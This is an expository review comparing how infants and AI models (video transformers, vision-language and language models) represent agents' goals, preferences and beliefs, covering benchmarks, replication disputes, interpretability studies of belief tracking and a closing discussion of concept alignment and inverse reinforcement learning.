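- Inaccessible goal: an agent switches to its less favoured object, either because walls now enclose the favourite or, unexpectedly, while the favourite is still within reach.
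- Efficient agent: an agent goes around an obstacle. The obstacle disappears, and the agent unexpectedly takes the old detour.
- Inefficient agent: an agent makes detours with nothing in its way. Infants then see it move efficiently or inefficiently in a changed grid. In the models' version, a detour counts as more surprising from an agent that used to be efficient.
- Instrumental action: an agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object. Later the barrier is no longer in the way, but the agent unexpectedly fetches the key anyway.

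Fifty-eight infants aged 11 months took part in 288 sessions over Zoom, with 47 to 49 sessions for each of the six tasks. They looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks, the preference task (p = 0.049) and the efficient-agent task (p = 0.008). An earlier round with 26 infants gave the same two results. The preference result was barely significant in each round, but the two rounds together are better evidence than either alone.

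The infants showed no sign of tying the preference to a particular agent. If anything, they looked longer at the new agent (p = 0.071). But the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, so the task measures how much the old agent's change of preference adds to looking, minus how much the new agent's novelty adds. A result near zero therefore doesn't show that the change of preference had no effect. Earlier experiments that did find agent-specific goals had put the new agent in both endings.

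Stojnić and colleagues offer similar explanations for other failures. Infants may see a rearranged grid as a new place, where old preferences need not hold, and they had never handled the key. The paper also concludes that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has been inefficient. The evidence for this is thin, since infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient ending (p = 0.119). The only support is that their looking pattern didn't differ significantly from the one in the efficient-agent task.

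### Networks trained on the cartoons

For comparison, Stojnić and colleagues used three small networks trained on thousands of practice cartoons supplied with the benchmark. These cartoons contain only expected behaviour and show the ingredients of the tasks separately. For example, an agent chooses between two objects, but both are right beside it. Two of the networks predict the agent's next movement, and the third predicts the next frame. Each network's surprise score was its highest prediction error at any moment of the test clip.

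Later researchers trained transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to relate to each other. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (2023), Hein and Diepold trained one to predict both the agent's next position and the next frame. Li, Yasuda and colleagues trained another to predict only the next frame, which makes it fully self-supervised. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues instead wrote a model of agents by hand.

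The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model found the unexpected ending more surprising. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Infants looked longer at the unexpected ending | Three early networks | Hein and Diepold's transformer | Li, Yasuda and colleagues' transformer | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Yes | 26–48 | 82 | 74 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | No | 48–50 | 49 | 50 | 99 |
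| Inaccessible goal | No | 74–82 | 90 | 79 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | Yes | 95–99.5 | 98 | 96–99.9 | 96 |
| Inefficient agent | No | 50–74 | 30 | 80 | 97 |
| Instrumental action | No | 67–80 | 93 | 59 | 98.5 |

The network that scored 26% on preference predicted in about three-quarters of pairs that the agent would return to the old place, whatever object was there. It had learned to predict by location, which Woodward's design rules out in infants. The two transformers mostly predicted a return to the old object.

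A model can get several of the high scores without any notion of a goal. In the inaccessible-goal task, suppose a network has learned only that agents go to objects they can reach, and nothing about which object the agent prefers. It gives each object a probability of 50% when both are in reach, and 100% to the reachable one when only one is. Its error is therefore lower when the preferred object is walled in, which counts as correct. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that their frame-predicting network does this, and Hein and Diepold found that their transformer's predictions were more spread out when both objects were within reach.

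The near-perfect efficiency scores also have a simple explanation, because agents in the practice cartoons never move inefficiently, and a network that has seen only direct routes will predict direct routes. Infants could likewise expect efficient reaching because they seldom see people reach for things indirectly. But frequency alone doesn't explain their reactions, since three-month-olds expect efficient reaching only if the hand visibly changes the object it touches.

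Hein and Diepold found that their transformer drew the familiar agent where the newcomer stood in 28% of the multi-agent cases they checked. In the practice cartoons for the key task, the key is always right next to the agent. When tested, the transformer predicted in 47% of cases that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was usually far away. It also made the barrier vanish towards the end of a clip in which nobody had used the key. The transformer that predicts only frames apparently also made the barrier fade after a certain number of frames, and it scored 21% on the version of the task in which the agent has to travel farther to the key.

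### Preference as a quantity

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model does so well because it contains the concepts that the benchmark tests. It gives each agent its own probabilities of choosing each object, and updates them with every choice. Suppose an agent has chosen the blue object over the red one eight times, and the model began with no opinion. The standard rule gives

P(blue next time) = (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%

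A newcomer starts again at 50%, which solves the multi-agent task. If a wall encloses the blue object, the model removes it from the options and rescales the rest. Each agent also has an efficiency β, which determines how likely it is to take an action a:

P(a) = exp( −β × cost(a) ) / Σ exp( −β × cost(k) )

The cost is the total effort of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and the sum runs over all available actions k. An agent with β = 0 moves at random. If two routes differ by two units, an agent with β = 2 takes the shorter one about 55 times as often as the longer one. The model infers both β and the preferences from the agent's movements, and the test clip counts as surprising if it leads to a large revision of either.

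This shows that a small set of assumptions is enough to solve the benchmark, but not whether those assumptions can be learned. The model also receives exact positions instead of pictures, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its final judgement on practice data.

The table also shows that a model can answer correctly without answering like an infant. The hand-built model is right on all six tasks, while the infants reacted to only two. Stojnić and colleagues put the reactions on a common scale and measured how far each early network's were from the infants'. The distances were between 0.30 and 0.49, while a hypothetical model whose surprise was always the same for both endings would have been closer, at 0.14. However, the measure penalises strong reactions as well as wrong ones, and infants' reactions are small. Since the size of a looking-time difference isn't a measure of surprise, whether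 a model's reactions go in the right direction is more meaningful than these distances.

### Pushed or moving by itself

A network could pass the preference task by learning that moving shapes go back to the object they touched before. Li, Yasuda and colleagues built a test that can detect this. A shape either starts moving by itself or moves only when a rotating spinner hits it, and in both cases it runs into the same one of two objects eight times. Then the objects swap places. A self-moving shape should go to the same object in its new place, while a pushed one should follow its old path.

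Their transformer was right 40.8% of the time for self-moving shapes and 53.5% of the time for pushed ones. Converting both figures into the share of pairs in which it predicted a return to the old object makes the problem clearer:

- self-moving shape: 40.8%
- pushed shape: 100 − 53.5 = 46.5%

So the network connected a shape with an object slightly more often when the shape had been pushed, the opposite of the expected result. It had scored 74% on preference in the original benchmark, but whatever it had learned there did not transfer to a slightly different cartoon.

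In another pair of tasks, an object moves to a different room, and the agent that wants it either sees the move or is away. The transformer scored 97.5% when the agent had seen the move and 2.4% when it hadn't. Both scores result from a single rule, that agents go to where the object is now, whether or not they saw it move.

These networks are all outdated. Hein and Diepold's transformer has about 770,000 parameters, while even a small V-JEPA has 115 million, and all of the networks were trained only on cartoons of this kind. We can't infer from their failures what larger models learn from video of real people.

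### Teaching animacy first

Understanding early that some things move by themselves and have goals might help infants learn everything else about people. Treger and Ullman (2025) tested this in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. They made sequences of pictures in which an actor goes to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. Animate actors, such as a girl or a dog, go to the same object in its new position, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, repeat their path. A network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right.

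One copy received a description of each scene and the word "animate" or "inanimate", with no hint of what the words implied. After training on 320 sequences, it made no mistakes with new objects. The other copy received only the description and reached about 80% accuracy, or 87% with four times as much data. On a longer version with actors that neither copy had seen before, the first again made no mistakes and the second reached 65%.

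This comparison is unfair, because in these sequences the label determines whether the actor follows the object or the path. A fairer experiment began each sequence with two extra pictures showing whether the actor moves by itself. One network first learned to sort actors by this clue from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task almost perfectly from another 640. A second network got all the pictures at once and had to learn without that training that self-movement mattered. It scored about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many, and 85% with the largest set.

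Both networks in that experiment had the clue, so the advantage came from learning the concept separately. But the researchers chose the concept and supplied the labels. The result supports the view that an early idea of animacy would help a learner, whether it comes from evolution or experience. It is not evidence that a self-supervised network would learn that idea by itself, and the second network was slow to do so even in a world where little else mattered.

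### Models of early 2026

Treger and Ullman also gave a version of Woodward's test to eight vision-language models, which take pictures or video and answer in text. Two hundred adults each watched one of the same videos. In each video, either an animate actor walks to one of two objects, or a pendulum knocks an inanimate actor towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next.

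The paper reports the percentage of correct answers for each kind of actor, which can mislead because a model that always predicts the old path gets every inanimate case right. The next table therefore shows how often each viewer chose a return to the old object. A viewer that distinguishes agents from things should choose it often for animate actors and rarely for inanimate ones.

| | Animate actor (%) | Inanimate actor (%) | Difference |
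|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

The differences between the models' responses to animate and inanimate actors suggest a more favourable reading than Treger and Ullman's, which stresses the models' limitations. The four strongest models all distinguish the two kinds of actor, and one does so more sharply than adults do. The differences for the other four models are small enough to be due to chance, given 100 videos of each kind. Claude Opus 4.6 has a bias towards the old path, which lowers its score on animate actors, but it still treats a girl differently from a ball.

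This ability may come from text, since these models were trained on many sentences about what girls and dogs want. So the test can't show that watching video is enough to learn what an agent is. V-JEPA 2 and similar models would be better subjects, but none of the studies described here includes a large self-supervised video model. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark's episodes are also too long for V-JEPA. They can last two minutes, and V-JEPA handles three or four seconds at a time, so by the test clip its input would no longer include anything the agent had done earlier. Researchers could shorten the episodes, since Hein and Diepold's transformer did almost as well on preference after one introductory clip as after eight.

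### Helpers, hinderers and the infant baseline

Comparisons like these depend on the infant results being solid, and some of them aren't. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. This became major evidence for the claim that infants evaluate other people's behaviour before they can talk. But in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though Hamlin had advised them on the procedure.

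A much larger attempt, ManyBabies 4, had the same result. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories and could include 567 of them in the analysis. Of those, 49.3% chose the helper.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, reply that the preference still appears in a meta-analysis that includes failed replications. In their new experiment, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that had always returned a lost ball than at one that had always taken it away. But when a puppet acted out of character once in five episodes, the preference became doubtful or disappeared, and the infants showed no surprise at the exception. So even if infants prefer helpers, they may not yet see helpfulness as a trait that persists despite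 one lapse.

A planned study in 37 laboratories is better evidence about its own procedure than a pool of mostly small studies, which may leave out unpublished failures. It doesn't settle the broader question. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say they can't tell whether the result reflects the infants, the displays used or the circumstances of the pandemic. They also warn that many infant measures are unreliable from one occasion to the next, a problem that testing more babies can't fix.

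Li, Yasuda and colleagues' transformer scored 61% on a task where an agent should approach another that has helped it, and 58% on the matching task about hindering. It isn't clear that the network falls short of an infant here, because the study didn't show these cartoons to infants and the infant research that inspired them is in dispute. Woodward's swap test has better support because many laboratories have repeated it, although Yuen and Hamlin note that attempts to replicate goal attribution have sometimes failed as well.

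### Telling a preference from a habit

A preference belongs to a particular agent and explains its choice between alternatives, so a learner that represents preferences will not always predict that a past action will be repeated. Suppose a shape has gone to a cup eight times while a ball was nearby, and the cup and ball then swap places. The table shows what three kinds of learner would predict for the shape's next trip.

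| What the learner saw | Habit of expecting the old path | Learned link between shape and cup | Concept of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape chose freely | Old place | Cup | Cup |
| A different shape takes over | Old place | No prediction | No prediction |
| Something pushed the shape each time | Old place | Cup | Old place |
| A wall closed off the ball each time | Old place | Cup | No prediction |

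Both transformers usually passed the first test. No trained network passed the second, and the only one given the third failed it. None of these network studies included the fourth test, which is the most revealing because the shape makes the same trips to the same cup whether or not the ball is available, and only the reason for the trips differs. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, eight free choices raise the probability of the cup to 90%, while eight forced ones leave it at 50%.

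Infants seem to take account of what a person can see when judging her preferences. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* describes experiments by Yuyan Luo and co-workers, one with infants as young as six months, in which a person repeatedly reached for one of two objects. When a screen hid the second object from her, the infants did not treat her reaches as a preference for the first.

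For a network, researchers would need the wall in every clip, so that its presence alone couldn't affect the error. In half the episodes the wall would block access to the ball, and in the other half it would stand in a corner. In the test, the wall would be gone and the shape would go to the ball. If the network's error is higher after free choices than after forced ones, it has used the alternatives the shape passed up.

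A network might still learn this contrast as one more regularity of cartoons with walls. A second test could vary the agent's effort instead. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues reported that after ten-month-olds saw an agent clear higher barriers for one target than for another, they expected it to choose that target when both were easy to reach. The cartoon could show the agent visiting both targets equally often, so that counting visits would not predict its choice. If a network passed the wall test and then, without further training, also predicted that the agent would choose the target it had cleared higher barriers to reach, the results would be hard to explain as learned regularities of the cartoons.

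## Objects and minds in models trained on text

The first stage of a language model's training is self-supervised. The network reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training reduces

error = −log P( actual next word | the text before it )

averaged over an enormous amount of text. Later stages train it on examples of good answers and reward it for correct or helpful ones. Language models are also the systems that people most want to align, since people already rely on them as assistants and software agents.

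Language models learn about objects and minds in nearly the reverse of the order infants do. Infants watch and handle things for months before they understand the word "want", and by then they already treat a reaching hand as having a goal. A language model's training text includes "want", "believe" and "hide" from the start, but its training may never include images of anyone hiding a toy. Vision-language models are usually trained on images late, when developers attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on text.

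### Twelve abilities, sorted by stage

If concepts of people and their wishes rest on earlier concepts of objects, a model trained this way might do well on the later concepts and badly on the earlier ones. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models for this pattern. Its 1,503 questions about pictures and videos cover 12 abilities, sorted into Piaget's stages. In one question about object permanence, a ball goes under one of several cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

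The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the abilities, not corrected for guessing. The sensorimotor stage lasts until about age two, the concrete operational stage runs from about seven to eleven, and the formal operational stage follows.

| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity | 79 | 63 | 64 |
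| Sensorimotor | Boundaries between objects | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Concrete operational | What others see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Formal operational | What others want | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Averaged over all abilities in each stage, o1 is 14 points behind people in the first stage, 15 behind in the second and 3 ahead in the third. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack the core knowledge that later abilities depend on in humans.

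That conclusion depends on how they sorted the abilities. They put "what others want" in the last stage, although infants attribute goals in their first year. If this ability is moved to an earlier stage to match the infant research, the models are good at one of the earliest abilities. The pattern then looks more like a weakness at tracking things and viewpoints in space than a missing first stage. Some models also show the opposite profile. QVQ-72B, for example, scored 83% on what others see and only 31% on what they want.

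Li and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on early abilities do well on later ones. Many of the correlations were below 0.4, and permanence, continuity and spatial understanding were only weakly related to most later abilities. Yet scores on most of the 12 abilities, including these three, predicted scores on other public benchmarks. Correlations across finished models can't show whether one ability grew out of another during training, so researchers would have to test checkpoints to find out.

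Larger models were better mainly at the later abilities. On seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages, accuracy rose significantly less with size than in the last stage, and it fell with size on questions about what others see. Models trained to reason step by step were no better overall than their ordinary counterparts. But giving models a short definition of the concept behind each question raised accuracy by more than 6%, so some failures came from not applying knowledge the models had.

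Li and colleagues tested whether correct answers came from understanding by pairing 45 questions with altered versions that kept the wording but reversed the correct answer. One original picture shows a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance. A model that relies on a shortcut gets the original right and the altered version wrong. GPT-4o and some other models scored well on the originals but below chance on the altered versions. Most models scored above chance on both, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. The experiment shows that shortcuts are common, but 45 pairs are too few to show which of the 12 concepts they replace.

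### When the water is poured

Conservation is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. Young children typically say that water poured into a taller glass has become more water. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 models on 192 videos in which someone spreads out coins, moves straws, reshapes playdough or pours liquid without changing the amount. Another 192 matched videos show the amount changing. The models saw between 3 and 16 frames of each video and chose from three answers, one for "the same" and two for different kinds of change. Six adults got 98% of a smaller set right.

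The best model averaged about 69%. Models that did better on one kind of video tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.51), because most of them favored the answer "the same". A model that always gives this answer gets half of the videos right, but never both videos of a pair. 82 of the 112 models got both videos right in under 10% of pairs.

Luo and colleagues report that only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat chance on pairs, but they set chance at one in three. Random guessing would get both videos in a pair right 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, or about 11%. So those three models are far above chance and a few others may be above it too, which makes the paper's title too strong.

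Tests with blank images give the best clue to the cause. When 62 of the models were given white images with the same questions, they answered "the same", the correct answer, on about 86% of the conservation items. With the real frames, they were right only about 60% of the time. The models had apparently learned the right answer from text, or at least the usual answer to such questions, and the real frames then made them less accurate. Adding more frames did not reliably help. In the one model that Luo and colleagues examined internally, wrong "same" answers were associated with more attention to the first frame, as if the network had not updated its record of the scene.

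Newer models score higher on visual tests, though unevenly. In *KidVis* (2026), which compares models with six- and seven-year-olds on such tests, GPT-4o scored 40 and GPT-5 scored 67. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT 5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and many open models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and arithmetic. Every model was near chance on mental rotation, where the choice is between a rotated copy of a shape and its mirror image. On stories about beliefs and emotions, the smallest models' errors resembled those of less able children, while larger models' answers resembled those of more able children. Neither study repeated the permanence or conservation tests, so the low scores on those tests come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

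### Stories about false beliefs

In the standard test of belief, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves the book to a basket. The question is where John will look for it when he comes back, and the correct answer is the box. Children begin to answer such questions correctly at about four.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with downloadable weights on 192 passages of this kind from a 2023 study. In half of the passages, John is present when the book moves. Each passage stops just before the place name, and the measure is

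log odds = log P("box") − log P("basket")

which should be positive if John was away and negative if he was watching. For 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what John knew. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in size added about 8 points.

People named the book's old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and so did most models. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range across models, so regularities in language could account for it. They don't seem to account for people's sensitivity to whether John saw the book being moved, which no model came close to matching. But Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which by late 2026 match people on many such tests, according to the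 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The training data of the leading models may include the classic false-belief stories many times over. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed details so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by making a mislabelled bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still gave the answer to the original story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on 14 new stories written on Ullman's principles. A correct answer with a correct reason earned up to one point.

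The four models together earned 36.5 of 40 points on ten of the stories, but only 1 of 16 on the other four. Two of those four stories involve transparent containers. In another, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu returns. The Claude model called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in full view, so Adu would see it when coming in.

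These are only four stories, and "look for" may suggest to a reader that the flower is out of sight. Still, the failures are informative because the model correctly worked out what Adu believed while away and missed only what Adu would see on returning.

Games test whether a model can act on its estimate of another player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it did better than people by adjusting to opponents of different sophistication.

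Earlier models earned less, but improved sharply when a prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing. The average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These gains don't seem to come from better reasoning about the opponent, since DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also earned more, so the prompt may have helped some models by making them less predictable. Sohail and colleagues also fitted models of the players' strategies, which are a better guide to how the players chose than the payoffs are.

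### Following a belief through the network

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model represents another person's belief and uses that representation. In 2024, researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read both what a character believed and what was true from inside models of 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that the representation of the truth was fairly stable, while the representation of the character's belief changed when irrelevant parts of the prompt did. The probes settled only part of the question, because a classifier can read information that the network doesn't use, as the results from the video models showed.

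Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, altered the activity inside Llama-3-70B. In the stories they gave it, one character fills a container with beer and a second fills another with coffee. The model is then asked what the second character believes is in the second container. The researchers proposed that the network labels characters, containers and drinks as first or second, uses the question to find the right label, and only then retrieves the drink with that label, rather than carrying the word "coffee" forward.

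They tested this by copying activity from a run on another story, in which the correct drink is tea and comes first. If the copied activity contains the drink, the answer should change to "tea". If it contains only the label "first", the answer should change to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer for either story. Copying from the middle layers, 34 to 52, produced "beer". Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The network therefore looks up the belief in steps, and each step affects the answer. When a sentence states that one character can see the other's actions, the network uses a further lookup to add what that character saw.

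Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, asked how a network keeps beliefs apart from facts. They tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on texts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. They found one component that holds the colour and another that is active when the question is asked and selects which colour to report. The component that holds the colour works the same way for beliefs and facts. When they removed the selector for beliefs from one model, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%, while removing an unrelated component of the same size had almost no effect.

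In another test, the text stated which of two painters a character had seen. Changing that statement changed the model's answer about the character's belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, an added sentence about what the character had seen hardly ever changed the answer.

A classifier in the same study used the activity at the colour word to classify the colour as part of a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy. But the component that controlled the answer at that word did not separate the two, so researchers who relied on the classifier would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

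*Mechanist* (2026) reports a related intervention. The researchers told a model that a speaker wrongly believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, then asked what the speaker thinks. The model answered 1, the true number. After the researchers amplified the components that carry attributed beliefs, it answered 3.

These experiments are good evidence that language models use representations of other people's beliefs to answer questions. They are narrower than a test of theory of mind, since the answers are single words and the stories follow fixed templates. Steele and colleagues point out that they did not test whether a model predicts how a person will act on a belief. The interventions also do not cover preferences, for which the evidence is behavioural, such as the scores on "what others want" and the results from Treger and Ullman's videos of animate and inanimate actors.

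### Missing foundations or another route

On one reading, concepts learned from text lack the early foundations that infants get from watching and handling things. They work in situations that people often write about but fail in unfamiliar ones. The flower story fits this reading well. The stories of Steele and colleagues state who saw what, and the models use that information. The flower story doesn't state that Adu can see the suitcase, so the reader has to know that a flower on top of something is visible from across a room, which few people would bother to write down. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Ullman's bag, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent one.

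The other reading is that text carries the same structure. People write about a world in which objects stay where someone left them and people act on what they know. A network that predicts such writing well has to track where things are and who knows what. The lookups in Llama-3-70B fit this reading because they work for new combinations of characters, containers and drinks. Progress on altered stories also supports it, because GPT-5 and its contemporaries solved most of the kinds of change that GPT-3.5 failed on, without having had an infant's experience.

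The low scores on pictures are weaker evidence for the first reading than they seem. A model that fails to follow a ball under moving cups may have a concept of object permanence but process images poorly, and the blank-picture result suggests something similar for conservation. The failures on altered stories are stronger evidence because those tests used no pictures.

On balance, the models seem to have learned from text how what people see affects what they believe, but not always how the layout of a room determines what each person can see. This conclusion rests on a handful of stories, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could add to the flower story that the top of the suitcase is visible from the door. If a model then answered correctly, it had lacked knowledge about lines of sight. If it still predicted that Adu would go to the chest, it would be following the plot of similar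 stories.

### Similar representations from language, pictures and action

If models can also learn the same structure from text, networks that learned from text and networks that learned by acting should represent things similarly. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a small network to control a simulated agent on a grid. The network learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations of how to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key". Its representation of the instructions began with no information about their meaning, so all of that information came from learning to act.

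Milano and Nolfi then compared how this network and several others arrange the 108 possible instructions, using a score based on each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.70 to 0.73 against language models such as Llama and against BLIP, which learned from captioned images. The language models matched each other about as closely. Picking 15 neighbours at random would give about 0.14. They conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared meanings.

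The wording of the instructions may produce much of this agreement. Each instruction combines one of six verb phrases, one of three objects and one of six colours, so it has 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 others that differ from it in only one part. Two networks that registered only shared words could therefore agree on most of the 15 neighbours. Word overlap can't fully explain the agreement, because CLIP and BERT also process the words and their match was clearly weaker. But 108 closely related commands provide little evidence about concepts such as belief or preference.

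Researchers also disagree about how much networks converge in general. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the overall similarity disappeared, though networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that networks also agree on which items are related across the whole set, but much less on exact distances. Both accounts are compatible with Milano and Nolfi's result, which concerns neighbours.

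An untrained network is a useful control here, as it was for V-JEPA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models resembled one another more than trained ones did. Part of the similarity between trained models therefore comes from their shared design. The trained models were most alike in how they initially processed problems, especially those they failed to solve, but their later processing differed.

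Similarity scores don't measure how a network uses its representations. In the experiments on Anna's cup, the same component held the colour for both beliefs and facts, and another determined whether the model reported the belief or the fact. Two networks could place "Anna believes the cup is blue" among the same neighbours, and one could still answer "red" when asked what Anna thinks.

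## What the comparison means for alignment

Suppose you ask an AI assistant to book a flight that your colleague Maria will like. She took the 6 a.m. flight on her last ten trips. A good assistant treats Maria, unlike the booking website, as someone with wishes. It considers that she may hate early flights and have taken them because her employer pays only for the cheapest ticket. It also asks her before giving her passport number to a hotel, because some uses of her details could harm her and need her consent.

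Alignment methods mostly assume that models already have concepts such as harm and consent. Developers write rules that use these words, and they train models to give answers that people rate highly. A rating is only a number, so a model can learn from it without any concept of a person. But its behaviour in cases that nobody rated depends on what it learned from the rated answers, for example whether it learned to help the user or only to sound friendly.

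### Concepts before values

Concept alignment means that a person and an AI system agree on the concepts they use to represent a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system has to get people's concepts right before it can get their values right, because what people value depends on how they represent a situation. For example, if you see someone standing in a bicycle lane and assume they know what it is, you might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

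The bicycle example concerns something one person failed to notice, but a system can also misunderstand a concept that nearly everyone shares. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem and mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow, because the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It also cites a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the speaker does fits both. Using the same word is therefore weak evidence of having the same concept.

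The example of a child and an adult sharing juice is meant to show that values depend on concepts. A young child thinks a taller glass contains more, so the two may disagree about a fair division even if both want equal shares. However, they could agree that one pours and the other picks a glass. This procedure would be fair even without a shared concept of volume, so concepts don't always have to come first.

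More recent work makes weaker claims. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also puts shared representations before values, but grants that training on human ratings works where people and the system already represent the situation similarly. *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes that people and AI systems repair misunderstandings as they work, and requires only enough agreement to do the task. The defensible claim is that ratings may not reveal that people and a system have different concepts, and that training on those ratings can then teach the wrong values.

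### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's actions and infers their reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It can then use the reward function to predict what they will do in new places. For example, if it learns from watching someone at home that she dislikes spinach, it can predict what she won't order in a restaurant.

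In the standard version, the observer compares reward functions using

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

where R is a candidate reward function and P(R) is its probability before the observer has seen anything. The probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(path | R) = Π π( action | situation; R, T )

Here T describes what each action leads to, and π gives the choices of someone who plans well for R in that world, apart from some random error. The observer normally uses its own knowledge of the world for T. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the person's simplified picture of the world, which they call a construal. The observer then infers both unknowns together:

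P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

This example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. Alice can get coffee from a bakery in a courtyard, which she prefers, or from a fast-food restaurant on the street. On Monday the courtyard gate is open, and she goes to the bakery. On Tuesday and Wednesday the gate is shut, and she goes to the restaurant. She could still reach the courtyard through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that.

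An observer knows about the building and assumes that Alice does too. It starts with no opinion about her favourite, and assumes that people choose their favourite 90% of the time when they can reach both places. The probability of her three choices is then

- if she prefers the bakery: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- if she prefers the restaurant: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

The observer wrongly concludes, with 90% confidence, that Alice prefers the restaurant. More data makes the error worse, because each further day with the gate shut multiplies the odds in favour of the restaurant by nine.

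A second observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice doesn't know about the building. If she doesn't, the restaurant was her only option on two of the days, so those choices had a probability of 1.

| | Alice knows about the building | Alice doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant | 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

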